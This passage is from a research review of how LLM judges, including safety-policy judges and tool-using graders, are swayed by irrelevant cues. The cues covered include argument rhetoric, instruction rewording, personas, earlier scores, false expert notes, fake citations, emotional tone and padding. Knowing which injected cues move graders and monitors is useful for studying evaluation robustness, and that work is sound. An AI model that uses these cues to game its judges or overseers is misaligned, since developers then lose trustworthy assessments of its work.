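A maths solution can be graded solely on whether its steps lead to the answer. An expert's approval doesn't make a faulty step correct, so a grader that raises the score when a solution cites such approval has made an error.

In a contested court case, by contrast, the parties have a right to argue their side, which means little unless their arguments can change the outcome. They may also raise a point that the court would have missed. But the court should decide on the merits rather than side with whoever has the better lawyer. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models as Legal Decision Tools*, therefore look for judges that are persuadable but not unduly so, and they do not claim to know exactly how persuadable a judge should be.

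To find questions without an agreed answer, the study used 15 appeal cases in which the human judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted as advocates, writing a total of 1,200 arguments of up to 300 words that covered both sides of every case. A model judge then read the facts and one argument for each side, always from different advocates, and decided which side should win.

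Each advocate argued for either side at random, so its share of wins should be close to half if the judge is unaffected by the quality of the arguments. For two advocates that meet in n trials and win m₁ and m₂ of them, the judge's persuadability is

p₂ = |m₁ − m₂| / 2n

If one advocate wins 75 of 100 trials, p₂ is 50/200, or 0.25. The judge's overall persuadability is the average of p₂ over all six pairs of advocates, weighted by the number of trials. Because a lead by either advocate counts as positive, chance alone produces a positive figure. With around 100 trials per pair, as here, that figure is about 0.04.

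All 20 judge set-ups scored above that, between 0.08 and 0.20, so the stronger advocate in a pair won about 58 to 70% of the time. The most persuasive advocate (usually GPT-5.1) beat the least persuasive (usually GPT-4o) in 63% to just over 90% of trials, depending on the judge.

### The effect of more thinking

The 20 set-ups form ten pairs, but not every pair compares thinking with no thinking. For the three largest commercial models, Suttle and Lillis only reduced the reasoning. One pair compares Mistral Small with its reasoning counterpart, Magistral. Suttle and Lillis also told every judge to think step by step before deciding, so even the standard models could write out their reasoning.

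The table lists the figure for less thinking first. Persuadability is the average of two versions of the experiment, one where the advocates saw a summary of the arguments from the real case and one where they did not. The last column comes from a separate test with only one side's argument. The judge decided the case from the facts alone, then again after reading an argument by GPT-5.1 for the side it had ruled against.

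| Judge | Persuadability, two sides | Verdicts changed, one side |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.123 → 0.105 | 18% → 11% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (3.1 in the last column) | 0.116 → 0.106 | 11% → 7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.118 → 0.102 | 19% → 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.192 → 0.172 | 76% → 74% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.148 → 0.182 | 81% → 93% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.139 → 0.163 | 29% → 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.140 → 0.193 | 77% → 82% |
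| GPT-5 nano | 0.085 → 0.135 | 82% → 70% |
| Mistral Small / Magistral | 0.108 → 0.105 | 75% → 86% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.129 → 0.122 | 81% → 72% |

With more thinking, the judge was less persuadable in six pairs and more persuadable in four. The only statistically significant difference was for GPT-5 nano, which extra thinking made more persuadable. In a second one-sided test, the judge also received its own first decision. Across both one-sided tests, the set-up with more thinking changed its verdict less often in 13 of 20 comparisons. Chance alone would produce a result at least that favourable about 13% of the time.

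A low persuadability score in the two-sided test can mean that a judge has a view of its own, or that it cannot tell a strong argument from a weak one. GPT-5 nano with minimal thinking had the lowest persuadability, but it changed its verdict in 58% of trials when Suttle and Lillis reversed the order of the parties, roughly what random choice would produce. With more thinking, this fell to 31% and its persuadability rose. That rise may be an improvement, because a judge has to follow the arguments before the better one can sway it.

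Size alone also doesn't explain why the large commercial models were steadier. They changed at most 19% of their verdicts after a one-sided argument, and the small ones changed between 29% and 82%. But DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-32B, which the researchers also class as large, changed between 74% and 93%. In the two-sided test, Qwen3-8B was less persuadable than Qwen3-32B.

The Claude models were especially sensitive to how the argument reached them. Sonnet with more thinking changed 11% of its verdicts when it read the opposing argument alone, but 55% when the argument came as a user's reply to its decision. Kim and Khashabi also found that models yield more in conversation than when they act as judges.

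### Whether legal content or wording persuaded the judges

A stronger advocate may find a better legal point or put the same point more convincingly. The main experiment changes both at once, so a judge's persuadability in that experiment is not a measure of its bias.

Suttle and Lillis tested whether the content of legal arguments matters by having an advocate argue against itself, with only one side shown the arguments from the real case. That side won more often in all eight match-ups, but in seven the margin was too small to be significant. The effect was largest for GPT-4o, the weakest advocate, whose side with the real arguments won 68% of trials when DeepSeek's standard model was the judge. Good legal points therefore seem to help, though they may account for only part of an advocate's success.

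Some judges' choices also correlated with the number of arguments each side made. Qwen3-8B with thinking on chose the side that made more arguments in 59% of trials, while Gemini 3 Pro with less thinking did so in 43%. A side may make more or fewer arguments when its case is weak, so this does not prove that the count itself persuaded the judges.

Two law graduates compared pairs of arguments for the same side. Both graduates ranked GPT-5.1 highest, as the model judges did, but only the model judges ranked GPT-4o lowest. This suggests that the model judges were reacting to something the graduates did not value. However, the graduates agreed with each other on only 100 of 180 pairs, so their choices are a weak standard for deciding which arguments should have won.

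### The missing comparison

The maths study used a checkable task and kept the content of the answers nearly fixed, but it didn't include reasoning models. The legal study included reasoning models and used contested questions, but its arguments differed in substance. Together, the two studies therefore can't show whether reasoning protects a judge from rhetoric on checkable tasks but not on others. The lack of a consistent effect in the legal cases isn't evidence that reasoning fails to protect judges there, since they may have been right to be persuaded by some of the arguments.

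Zhao and colleagues come closest to the comparison needed here. They switched thinking on and off in three hybrid models and tried to persuade them on exam questions and matters of opinion. On exam questions the models had first answered correctly, thinking reduced how often they switched to the wrong option by 3.4 percentage points when the persuader sent only its final message, and by 10.4 points when it included its chain of thought. The models were easier to persuade on matters of opinion, but thinking sometimes helped them resist those arguments too. When Qwen2.5-7B tried to persuade Hunyuan-7B, Hunyuan moved 87% of the possible distance towards Qwen's position on a five-point scale without thinking, and 53% with it.

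These models were taking part in a discussion rather than judging answers, and the persuasive messages differed between the two tasks. In the main tests, the models also had to reply with a single letter, so they couldn't write out their reasoning when thinking was off. Changing an answer on a matter of opinion also isn't clearly an error.

A proper test would add the same appeals and the same change of tone to wrong proofs and to the rejected answers in preference pairs, and have hybrid models judge both with thinking on and off. It would also need each judge's consistency rate and a control version with a neutral sentence. If thinking reduced the excess over these baselines for proofs but not for preferences, neither the cue nor the choice of models could explain the difference.

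## Rewording the judge's instructions and context

Besides the answers, a judging prompt contains an instruction, sometimes a description of the judge's role, and often notes from an earlier stage of the evaluation. Researchers have changed each of these while leaving the answers unchanged. Most judges were sensitive to at least some of the changes, and judges were not clearly less sensitive on tasks with a checkable answer. In one experiment, some judges used tools to confirm that a piece of work was correct, then failed it because of a false note about an expert's opinion.

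### Two wordings of one instruction

*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) measures how much the instruction's wording matters by testing 25 judges from six providers on 880 items, each with two wordings of the same instruction. One pair is "Is this statement factually correct? Answer YES or NO only." and "Is the following statement accurate? Answer with one word: YES or NO."

The items cover four tasks. For factuality, the judge decides whether a statement is true. For coherence, it rates a summary from 1 to 5, and the reference is the average rating of three experts. For relevance, it picks the passage that better answers a medical query. For preference, it picks the response that most human voters preferred. The researchers showed the pairs in the last two tasks in both orders.

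The researchers gave each judge every item four times, twice with each wording, to calculate its consistency rate, robustness rate and excess. Some judges gave conflicting answers to identical prompts, even though all but one ran at temperature zero.

Suppose a judge picks answer k with probability pₖ under one wording and qₖ under the other, and its runs are independent. Its two runs agree with probability Σpₖ² under the first wording and Σqₖ² under the second, while a run with each wording agrees with probability Σpₖqₖ. The expected excess is therefore

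½(Σpₖ² + Σqₖ²) − Σpₖqₖ = ½Σ(pₖ − qₖ)²

This is never negative, so even a slight difference in probabilities between two wordings will produce a positive excess in a large enough test. An excess above zero is therefore weak evidence of a problem. Bellibatlu and colleagues instead tested whether the excess was above 0.02, the smallest effect they considered meaningful in practice, although they chose that threshold after seeing the first judge's results.

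Under this formula, noise can also hide an effect. If rewording lowers the chance of a YES from 90% to 70% on every item, the excess is only 0.04. A perfectly consistent judge that switches from YES to NO on a fifth of the items has an excess of 0.20, although its share of YES answers also falls by 20 points. For this reason, the researchers excluded the 11 of their 98 combinations of judge and task that had a consistency rate below 0.90.

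Claude Haiku 4.5 shows the same problem in practice. When the researchers called the model directly, its consistency rate on coherence was 0.998 and its robustness rate was 0.792. When they ran it through agent software that sent it fifty items at a time, the rates fell to 0.684 and 0.560. The excess shrank from 0.206 to 0.124, even though the judge had become both less consistent and less robust.

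### Which tasks were most sensitive

The standard errors in this table allow for similarities between models from the same developer.

| Task | Judges included | Average excess | Standard error | Above 0.02? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 19 | 0.181 | 0.026 | yes |
| Factuality | 24 | 0.057 | 0.012 | yes |
| Preference | 20 | 0.045 | 0.012 | not established |
| Relevance | 24 | 0.034 | 0.010 | not established |

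Seven of the 25 judges are Alibaba models, which probably share training data and methods, so they are not seven independent pieces of evidence. If every judge counted as independent, the excess would be significantly above 0.02 on all four tasks. Under the stricter assumption that related judges are not independent, it is significantly above 0.02 only for coherence and factuality. Preference falls just short, with a p-value of about 0.04 before correcting for testing four tasks and 0.08 after. The published table labels the first figure as corrected, but it matches an uncorrected test. The effects on preference and relevance are still above zero, but their practical importance remains unclear.

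Bellibatlu and colleagues also withdrew their claim that the task matters more than the choice of judge. They made that claim in the paper's first version, in April 2026, when they had tested only three judges, all from Anthropic. The excess for coherence now ranges from 0.062 to 0.332 across 19 judges, a wider spread than the typical judge shows between its best and worst tasks.

Coherence was the most sensitive task partly because it has five possible answers. When the researchers merged ratings of 4 and 5 into "high" and the rest into "low", the average excess fell to 0.074, about 1.3 times the figure for factuality. Most of the changed ratings had moved by one point.

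Factuality and preference are easier to compare because both give the judge two choices. The excess was 0.012 larger for factuality, where the verdict can be checked, than for preference. That gap is no bigger than the standard error of either figure, so it does not show that rewording affects factuality verdicts more, but there is no sign that being checkable protects a verdict from rewording. The comparison is still imperfect because the judge assesses one statement for factuality and two responses for preference.

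These results are weak evidence about the effect of reasoning, because the researchers suppressed it wherever a provider allowed them to. Their judges include Mistral Small and its reasoning counterpart, Magistral. The excess was 0.114 for Mistral Small and 0.140 for Magistral on factuality, 0.126 and 0.124 on coherence, and 0.114 and 0.088 on relevance. Neither model had a consistently larger excess, and it is unclear how much Magistral was able to reason.

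The study also assumes that the paired instructions call for the same judgment. An automated check confirmed that both wordings in each pair call for the same set of answers, but no independent reader compared all forty pairs. Some wordings also differ in how firmly they require a one-letter reply. On the relevance task, 33% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers were unreadable under one wording and 12% under the other. The study counts an unreadable answer as a disagreement, so it excludes this case from its comparisons of tasks and judges.

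Li and colleagues found with RobustJudge that the prompt template affected how judges performed under attack. This is separate from its effect without an attack, because two templates could produce the same verdicts on ordinary answers while one left the judge more exposed to an injected instruction.

### Rewording a safety policy

A judge that checks whether an AI agent behaved safely has a policy in its prompt that defines what counts as safe. Changing the policy's meaning should therefore change some verdicts, while changing only its wording should not. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) tested both kinds of change. To change only the wording, they changed the sentence structure, replaced words with synonyms or moved exceptions to the front, and three annotators certified that the meaning had stayed the same. They changed the meaning by switching between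 strict and lenient policies.

Rewording the policy without changing its meaning changed up to 9.1% of verdicts beyond the judge's ordinary noise. Of these rewrites, moving the exceptions had the largest effect on three of the four main judges. Switching from a strict to a lenient policy changed between 32% and 71% of verdicts, almost always from unsafe to safe. The smallest effect of changing the meaning was more than three times the largest effect of rewording, although Weng and colleagues describe the two effects as comparable in strength.

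They also report that, under rewrites that kept the meaning, 18 to 43% of all changed verdicts occurred on clear cases. This share includes changes due to chance. For GPT-5.6 Sol, a larger judge added as a check, the share was 31%, but the rewrites changed no more of its verdicts than repeating the prompt did. So for that judge, the share does not show sensitivity to wording.

### Giving the judge a persona

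A persona is an instruction to judge in a certain role, such as a strict academic reviewer or a supportive teacher. In *SLMJURY*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) tested six personas on five judge models with at most 14 billion parameters each. Each judge read a question, the correct answer and another model's solution, then decided whether the solution was correct. It either replied at once in at most ten tokens or reasoned first, with a limit of 8,192 tokens.

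The table shows the gap between each judge's highest and lowest accuracy across the six personas, in percentage points.

| Judge | Immediate verdict | Verdict after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.08 | 0.49 |
| Phi-4 | 0.55 | 1.36 |
| Phi-4-mini | 1.06 | 11.74 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1.39 | 0.30 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.49 | 6.15 |

Qwen3-14B's accuracy stayed between 89.32% and 89.40% when it answered immediately. Llama was much less stable, and the lenient persona cut its accuracy from 86.79% to 76.59%. Phi-4-mini had its worst result when it reasoned first under the strict persona, which led it to reject correct solutions and lowered its accuracy from 87.61% to 75.70%.

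Laddha and colleagues suggest that each additional token of reasoning gives the persona another chance to influence the judge. They did not test this conjecture, and it fits only three of the five judges. Llama, which was the least stable when the judges gave immediate verdicts, became more stable when it reasoned, and so did Qwen3-4B.

Only two of the five judges, the Qwen3 models, used a trained thinking mode. Llama, Phi-4 and Phi-4-mini are standard models that wrote out their steps because they were prompted to, so Phi-4-mini's collapse is not evidence about reasoning models. With thinking on, one Qwen3 model became steadier and the other slightly less steady.

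Accuracy can vary little even when individual verdicts change, because changes in opposite directions offset each other, and the study reports no robustness rates. Some personas also change the task. The lenient persona includes an instruction to give partial credit, which conflicts with the main prompt's instruction to consider only the final answer. A judge that accepts a wrong solution with sensible steps may therefore be following the persona's instruction.

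All the persona tests used questions with a known answer, which the judge could see. Laddha and colleagues also had small models score summaries and conversations, but without personas, so it is unknown whether Qwen3-14B would be as steady across personas when judging quality.

### A score from an earlier round

Many automated systems ask a judge to score a text, have another model revise it and then ask for a new score. If the old score remains in the prompt, it may influence the new one. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 20 fixed texts, five each from summarisation, code review, creative writing and factual question answering. The judges gave scores from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark.

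In one condition, the prompt contained no history. In another, it labelled the text as a revision and gave an attempt number and an earlier score. The researchers drew that score at random from below 3.99, so it contained no information about the text. They repeated each prompt 100 times at each of four temperatures and obtained 185,271 valid scores across all conditions. Averaging so many runs greatly reduces the chance variation that complicates tests based on a single verdict.

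| Judge | Change in score | Change in pass rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.706 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.411 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.269 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.254 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.233 | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.072 | −5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.025 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.009 | +4.2 |

For every model except Llama 3.1 8B, the 95% interval for the change in score lies entirely below zero. DeepSeek-R1 had the third-largest drop, but the study did not include V3 for comparison, so the effect of reasoning remains unknown. The researchers tried asking for a chain of thought with only one model on one task, and it did not reduce the shift.

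Scores fell even on factual questions, by an average of 0.338, compared with 0.322 on summaries, 0.282 on creative writing and only 0.047 on code review. With five texts in each category, the small differences among the first three mean little. The factual task is also less objective than its name suggests, because the judges were scoring the quality of answers rather than marking them right or wrong. The researchers had asked a model to make these answers competent but not exceptional, which leaves room for doubt between a 3 and a 4.

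Adding a history with a failing score shifted GPT-4.1's scores markedly, but changing the earlier score within the failing range made comparatively little difference. Anchoring usually means that a number pulls a judgment towards itself, so an earlier score of 0.5 should have lowered the new score much more than an earlier score of 3.5. GPT-4.1 may instead have been reacting mainly to being told that the text had failed before. Like an alleged majority, an earlier failure would be relevant evidence if it were true.

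A separate test used company data with human labels. The judges sorted items into categories, and the history contained a wrong category instead of a low score. This history moved 10.18% of correct judgments to the wrong category, so the effect is not limited to scores on a scale.

### A judge that can check the facts itself

The judges discussed so far could only read the prompt. Developers also give judges tools to run code, query a database or inspect files, which should make a false note easier to reject. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four judges: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, Qwen3-235B and GPT-OSS-120B. They assessed agents' work on five datasets covering web research, files, databases, terminal commands and software repairs. Programs independent of the judges determined whether each task had succeeded.

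The researchers had each judge assess a piece of work three times and took the majority verdict. They then repeated this with a note attributing the opposite verdict to a domain expert. Up to 40% of the verdicts that were initially correct became wrong with the note, depending on the judge and dataset. Every judge lost some correct verdicts on every dataset. A small part of this effect may be noise, because taking the majority of three runs reduces the role of chance but does not remove it.

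In one example, an agent had to move 200 rows of data into a new database. The judge queried the database, confirmed that all 200 rows were there and gave a score of 0.99. When given a false note from a supposed expert, the judge confirmed the same 200 rows but deferred to the note, lowered its score to 0.70 and failed the agent.

Brown and colleagues used another language model to compare the judges' behaviour with and without the note. It classified 67 to 75% of the two Claude judges' harmful changes as over-trust, meaning the judge investigated, reached the correct conclusion and then deferred to the note. The smaller judges more often invented support for the note or stopped looking too early. This classification depends partly on the judges' written reasoning, which may not reveal what determined the verdict.

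Harmful changes were slightly more common in longer investigations for the Claude judges and slightly less common for the other two. The researchers conclude that the note most affects the judges that investigate hardest. But difficult cases probably take longer to investigate and leave more room for doubt, which could produce the same correlation even if the extra checking helped.

In tests on Sonnet 4.6, a note asserting that an error was present had much more effect than one asking the judge to check for it, and "definitely" had more effect than "might". A note that named a source but made no claim had about the same effect as unrelated text of the same length. On four of the five datasets, judges were more easily persuaded to fail correct work than to pass faulty work. This may be because a judge needs only one failed test to refute the claim that an agent met all its requirements, but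 must check every requirement to refute the claim that it missed some.

The same reasoning suggests a partial defence of the judges. Confirming 200 rows doesn't prove that the agent met every other requirement, so an expert's doubts could deserve some weight, but they deserve much less once the judge has checked everything the task asked for.

In the cases of over-trust, the judge had already found the answer but gave the note more weight. Being able to work out the answer is therefore not enough to make a judge resist a cue, although R1's steadiness in maths had suggested it was. Checkable facts may still help, since judges changed fewer verdicts on software repairs, which come with tests they can run, than on file tasks. However, Brown and colleagues did not measure how easy each dataset was to verify. They also did not include a task that depends on preference, so their results cannot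 show whether judges defer to the note more often when there is nothing to check.

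## The 2024 tests repeated on judges of 2026

Most of the judges discussed so far are models from 2023 to 2025, and few of the experiments separated bias from chance. In October 2026, Lukassen and colleagues ran CALM's tests on two judges from the original study, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, and on five models from 2026. They corrected the results for chance. The order of the answers hardly affects the newer models' verdicts, but an emotional tone or a fake citation still changes many of them.

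The five newer models include both reasoning and standard judges, and neither group was clearly more robust. A stable verdict in these tests is not necessarily a sign of good judgment, because a judge that misses everything relevant can also give the same verdict every time. On questions of preference, it is also often unclear which verdict would have been right.

### Fifteen judges and twelve tests

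Besides the seven language models, Lukassen and colleagues tested eight typed decision models. A typed decision model receives a text and a question with fixed options, and returns a probability for each option without writing any text. For the train-ticket prompt, it might return 0.8 for answer A and 0.2 for answer B, making the verdict A. Most of these models are language models retrained to give probabilities. They appeal to people who need many verdicts, because a typical decision model costs 37 times less than a 2026 language model and answers six times as fast.

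All the judges received CALM's prompt, which includes an instruction to ignore the order and length of the answers and the names of the assistants. The language models also had to write a short explanation. The two that require hidden reasoning, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, used it at a low setting. Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Qwen3.8-27B ran with reasoning off, so they count as standard models here.

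The researchers changed CALM's design in three ways. They shuffled the answers so that the better one came first in only half of the items. They added padding and fake citations to the better answer as well as the worse one, to detect judges that mark answers down for these cues. They also added a neutral note that one assistant is a software engineer, to measure how much any added note changes a verdict.

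The researchers sent each of the 972 original prompts twice to calculate the excess, the share of verdicts that changed beyond what chance would explain. They count an effect as a bias only if the whole 95% confidence interval for the excess lies above 5 percentage points. Without this threshold, almost any effect would count as a bias in a judge whose verdicts seldom change by chance. Of 88 combinations of a decision model and a test, 81 showed a statistically significant effect, but only 43 passed the threshold. The 5-point threshold is a judgment call, and a smaller effect may still be harmful if a developer uses the judge millions of times.

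### What changed between 2024 and 2026

The table gives the excess in changed verdicts per 100.

| Cue | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | GPT-6.1 Sol | Sonnet 5.5 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Qwen3.8-27B | Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers swapped | 37 | 21 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Majority for the worse answer | 15 | 3 | 1 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 3 |
| Strong model's name on the worse answer | 10 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
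| Emotional tone on either answer | 17 | 30 | 38 | 29 | 31 | 35 | 35 |
| Fake citation on the worse answer | 13 | 12 | 32 | 14 | 9 | 12 | 12 |
| Fake citation on the better answer | 7 | 14 | 29 | 31 | 35 | 29 | 26 |
| Padding on the worse answer | 16 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Padding on the better answer | 7 | 4 | 19 | 14 | 13 | 10 | 17 |

Position bias has fallen the most, from 37 and 21 points to between 1 and 6. With reasoning switched off, Sonnet reached 3 points and Qwen and Haiku 6, so extended reasoning was not necessary for low bias, though these models may still benefit from reasoning done during training. The confidence intervals for Qwen and Haiku reach 10 and 9 points, so a small bias remains possible. Both also changed about 15 verdicts in 100 when the answers swapped places. Most of those changes were due to chance, but they still affect anyone who relies on a single verdict.

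The newer models also mostly ignore claims that a majority prefers one answer, as well as the names of well-known models. Better instruction-following might explain part of the improvement, since the prompt includes instructions to disregard order and names. But the prompt doesn't mention majorities, and the newer models marked down padded answers despite being instructed to disregard length.

The two reasoning judges do not stand out as more resistant than the other three. GPT-6.1 Sol reacts more than any other judge to tone and to a citation on the worse answer. Gemini is near the middle on tone but reacts the most to a citation on the better answer. The comparison gives no sign that reasoning brings a large general advantage, but it cannot isolate the effect of reasoning because it covers five models from four developers, with reasoning at a low setting.

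Whether the 2026 models are less biased overall than GPT-4o depends on which tests are counted. Across all twelve, GPT-4o averages 8.7 points and the median newer model 9.7. Across CALM's own nine tests, averages calculated from the published figures are about 9 for GPT-4o, slightly higher for GPT-6.1 Sol, and between 7 and 8 for the other four newer models. The three added tests make the newer models look worse because two of those tests place a cue where these models react to it.

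### Tone, citations and padding

Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone cut the median accuracy of the five newer models from 97% to 30%. Accuracy was 99% when the worse answer was rewritten instead. An angry tone in the better answer did the most harm. The median newer judge kept only 20% of its verdicts, compared with 56% when the tone was cheerful.

The researchers also asked how much these changes depend on the rewritten answer and how much on the judge. In a statistical model, differences between the prompts accounted for 90% of the variation in which of the language models' verdicts changed when the answer was given an emotional tone. Some rewrites changed the verdict of almost every judge, and others changed almost none. The models may all be biased against emotional answers, or some rewrites may also have made the better answer less clear, in which case the judges were right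 to mark it down. Only having people judge the same rewrites could show which explanation is correct.

Fake citations now have the opposite effect to the one CALM described. GPT-3.5 Turbo was more likely to choose an answer with a fake citation, but GPT-4o and all five newer models were less likely to. For the newer models, median accuracy rose from 67% to 89% when the worse answer had the citation and fell to 31% when the better one did.

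In the second result, accuracy fell by more than half when the citation was on the better answer, so the newer judges were apparently reacting against the citation, not checking the answers more carefully. The 2025 cue experiments did not include this test, but they did find that a fake reference on the worse answer raised accuracy on one set of preference pairs. The same explanation now seems more likely for that increase, although the judges and citations were different.

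But rejecting an answer over its citation isn't necessarily a mistake, because all the citations are invented and some are absurd. One answer to a puzzle about a bird leaving its nest quotes Nelson Mandela repeating the answer word for word and praising it as a metaphor for autonomy. A careful human judge might well trust that answer less. A test with real citations would show whether these models reject answers only for fabricated citations or for any citation.

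When the better answer was padded with redundant text, all five newer models marked it down by enough to count as a bias, while GPT-3.5 Turbo was more likely to choose it. CALM's own test would have missed this penalty. But a similar doubt applies here, because redundant text can also make an answer less clear and part of the penalty may have been justified. In one example, padding turns a one-line subtraction into a longer passage that ends by saying the result "can be firmly concluded".

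### Why the factual set looks worse

Cues reduced accuracy more on the factual set than on the preference set. GPT-6.1 Sol's accuracy fell from 94% to 77% on the factual set and from 76% to 72% on the preference set. The other four newer models lost between 12 and 17 points on the factual set and between 3 and 6 on the preference set. This appears to contradict the earlier conclusion that judges are steadier on facts.

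The two sets received different cues, however, and only tone and padding count toward the factual figure. GPT-6.1 Sol was 18% accurate when the better answer had an emotional tone and 98% when the worse one did, an average of 58% for the tone test. With padding, it was 75% accurate when the better answer was longer and 98% when the worse one was. The factual figure is the mean of 58, 75 and 98, which is 77%, so the whole drop comes from cases where the better answer had the emotional tone or the padding.

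On the preference set, large effects cancel out in the average. In the citation tests, GPT-6.1 Sol chose the better answer in 59% of pairs before a citation was added, 94% when the worse answer had the citation and 27% when the better one did. The last two figures average about 60%, almost the same as the starting figure, although a citation on either answer changed roughly 30 verdicts in 100 beyond chance. The other cues on this set, such as order, names and identity notes, had little effect on GPT-6.1 Sol, which lowers its average loss further.

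The ranking might have reversed, with the preference set looking worse, if the researchers had put citations on the factual answers and emotional tones on the preferred ones. Both answers in each factual pair are correct, so the result doesn't show whether reasoning protects a judge when one answer contains an error it can find.

The preference set contains a more useful comparison, because its pairs received the same cues regardless of their source. One source, Py-DPO, pairs tested code with code written by open models. Another, Emerton-DPO, pairs answers by two versions of GPT-4. For the decision models, the odds of a changed verdict on Py-DPO were 0.40 times those on Emerton-DPO, after the researchers adjusted for the model's initial confidence and the cue it received. This fits the idea that verdicts change less often when the difference between two answers can be checked. But the gap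 in quality may also be wider in the Py-DPO pairs, and a decision model cannot work through a program in writing before it answers.

### A language model and two decision models built on it

Perplexity Decider and Clef are decision models built on Qwen3.8-27B that don't write explanations, so comparing them with Qwen seems to test the effect of removing the explanation. When told that a majority favored the worse answer, Qwen changed 6 verdicts in 100 beyond chance, Perplexity Decider changed 26 and Clef changed 27. Writing a reason may have protected Qwen. Claude Sonnet 5.5, for instance, wrote in one explanation that popularity is not a measure of accuracy and kept its verdict.

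But the decision models differ from Qwen in other ways besides giving no explanation. Their developers retrained them, they receive the question in a structured request, and their verdict comes from a probability rather than generated text. Lukassen and colleagues therefore do not attribute the difference to any one cause.

Their own results show that the layout of the request can matter a lot. In the main experiment, the two answers and the claim about the majority formed one block of text, and Clef kept 73% of its verdicts. When the same words arrived in separate labelled fields, Clef kept 93%, still without writing an explanation. Perplexity Decider improved only from 74% to 80%. Two decision models from other developers, Solar Decide and Tev1, changed 3 and 4 verdicts in 100 beyond chance in the original layout, so a judge can resist a false claim about the majority without writing an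 explanation.

The explanation did not help with every cue. Under emotional tone, Qwen's excess was 35 points, compared with 29 for each of the two decision models. Even a clean comparison would measure only the effect of a short explanation, because Qwen's trained reasoning was off. Testing the reasoning itself would require running Qwen3.8-27B on the same prompts in three ways: with a bare verdict, with a short explanation and with reasoning on.

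The probabilities show how close each decision was, which a written verdict does not show. Outside the tests of emotional tone and of citations on the better answer, cues changed 30% of the decision models' verdicts with a probability below 0.6, but only 3% of those above 0.9. An irrelevant remark therefore mostly changes decisions that were nearly even. This could make preference questions look more vulnerable even if a judge handles the cue in the same way, because pairs of similar quality produce more close decisions. Emotional tone on the better answer, however, reversed about half of the verdicts with a probability above 0.9.

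A cue can also change the probability without changing the verdict. When the cue was tone, order, an alleged majority or a citation on the worse answer, the median decision model kept its verdict but changed its probability by more than 0.10 on 19 to 24% of prompts. A count of changed verdicts misses these shifts, but they would affect a new model trained with the probability as its reward.

### A stable verdict can still miss a relevant change

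Six of the eight decision models gave the same verdict on more than 99.7% of repeated preference prompts, but tone and order biased all eight. A judge can therefore be consistent on identical prompts without being robust. Robustness does not guarantee good judgment either, because a judge that always chose the same answer whatever the text would pass any test that counts only unwanted changes.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, measure two rates. S is the share of verdicts that stay the same after an edit that should not matter, and R is the share that change after an edit that should. A judge that never changes its verdict has S = 1 and R = 0, while one that changes its verdict after every edit has S = 0 and R = 1. Averaging the two rates would give both of these useless judges 0.5, so the researchers report S and R separately.

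In August 2026 they applied this to judging whether a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence. Suppose the evidence supports the sentence "The method may improve performance in this basin." Changing "this basin" to "all basins" widens the claim's scope. Changing "may improve" to "substantially improves" makes the claim stronger without widening it. Either change should affect a judge of overstatement, but a new sentence order should not.

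Three people labelled 478 edits without knowing which sentence in each pair had been edited. The researchers kept the 246 relevant and 96 irrelevant edits for which the majority label matched the intended one. Seven language models then graded the sentences, and the researchers converted the grades into verdicts using a separate cut-off for each model. On average, the models kept 94.5% of their verdicts under irrelevant edits but changed only 31.9% under relevant ones.

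The first figure is partly a product of the design, since the researchers chose each cut-off so that the judge would keep at least 90% of its verdicts under irrelevant edits. The finding is that the judges responded little to relevant edits at that level of stability. Irrelevant edits changed 5.5% of verdicts, and relevant edits changed only about 26 percentage points more. The best judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, changed 56% of its verdicts after relevant edits, while Llama 4 Scout changed 9%. Llama looks better by the usual measure of robustness, the share of verdicts kept under irrelevant edits, which was 98% for Llama and 92% for Haiku.

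All seven judges detected a wider claim more often than a stronger one (38% versus 26% on average). They detected the removal of a hedge such as "may" least often, and it changed 21% of verdicts. The paper's abstract reports that a demand for accuracy affects scope and strength in opposite ways, but its main text states that this experiment has not been run.

Judges do notice some kinds of error, despite the low value of R. Chen and colleagues believe that earlier work on judges measured only S, but CALM's fallacy test also changes something that should matter. When GPT-4-Turbo made the reasoning in the better answer nonsensical, the five newer models tested by Lukassen and colleagues reacted correctly in 89 to 97% of cases. However, those rewrites are obvious, and one works out the price of a pen with unicorn horns and a dragon's scale. Weng and colleagues likewise found that judges react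 strongly when a safety policy changes from strict to lenient. Removing a single "may" is a much smaller change, and some grading scales may be too coarse to register it.

The human labels also suggest that padding may not be a neutral cue. For 67% of the first batch of padded sentences, a majority of the annotators thought the padding had changed the claim, because phrases such as "as is well known" assert something that the evidence did not state. After the researchers filtered out such phrases, the figure fell to 11%, but the annotators still disagreed too often about padded sentences for the test to include them. Some of the judges in October 2026 may have been reacting to similar additions when they marked down padded answers.

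### Preferences that contradict each other

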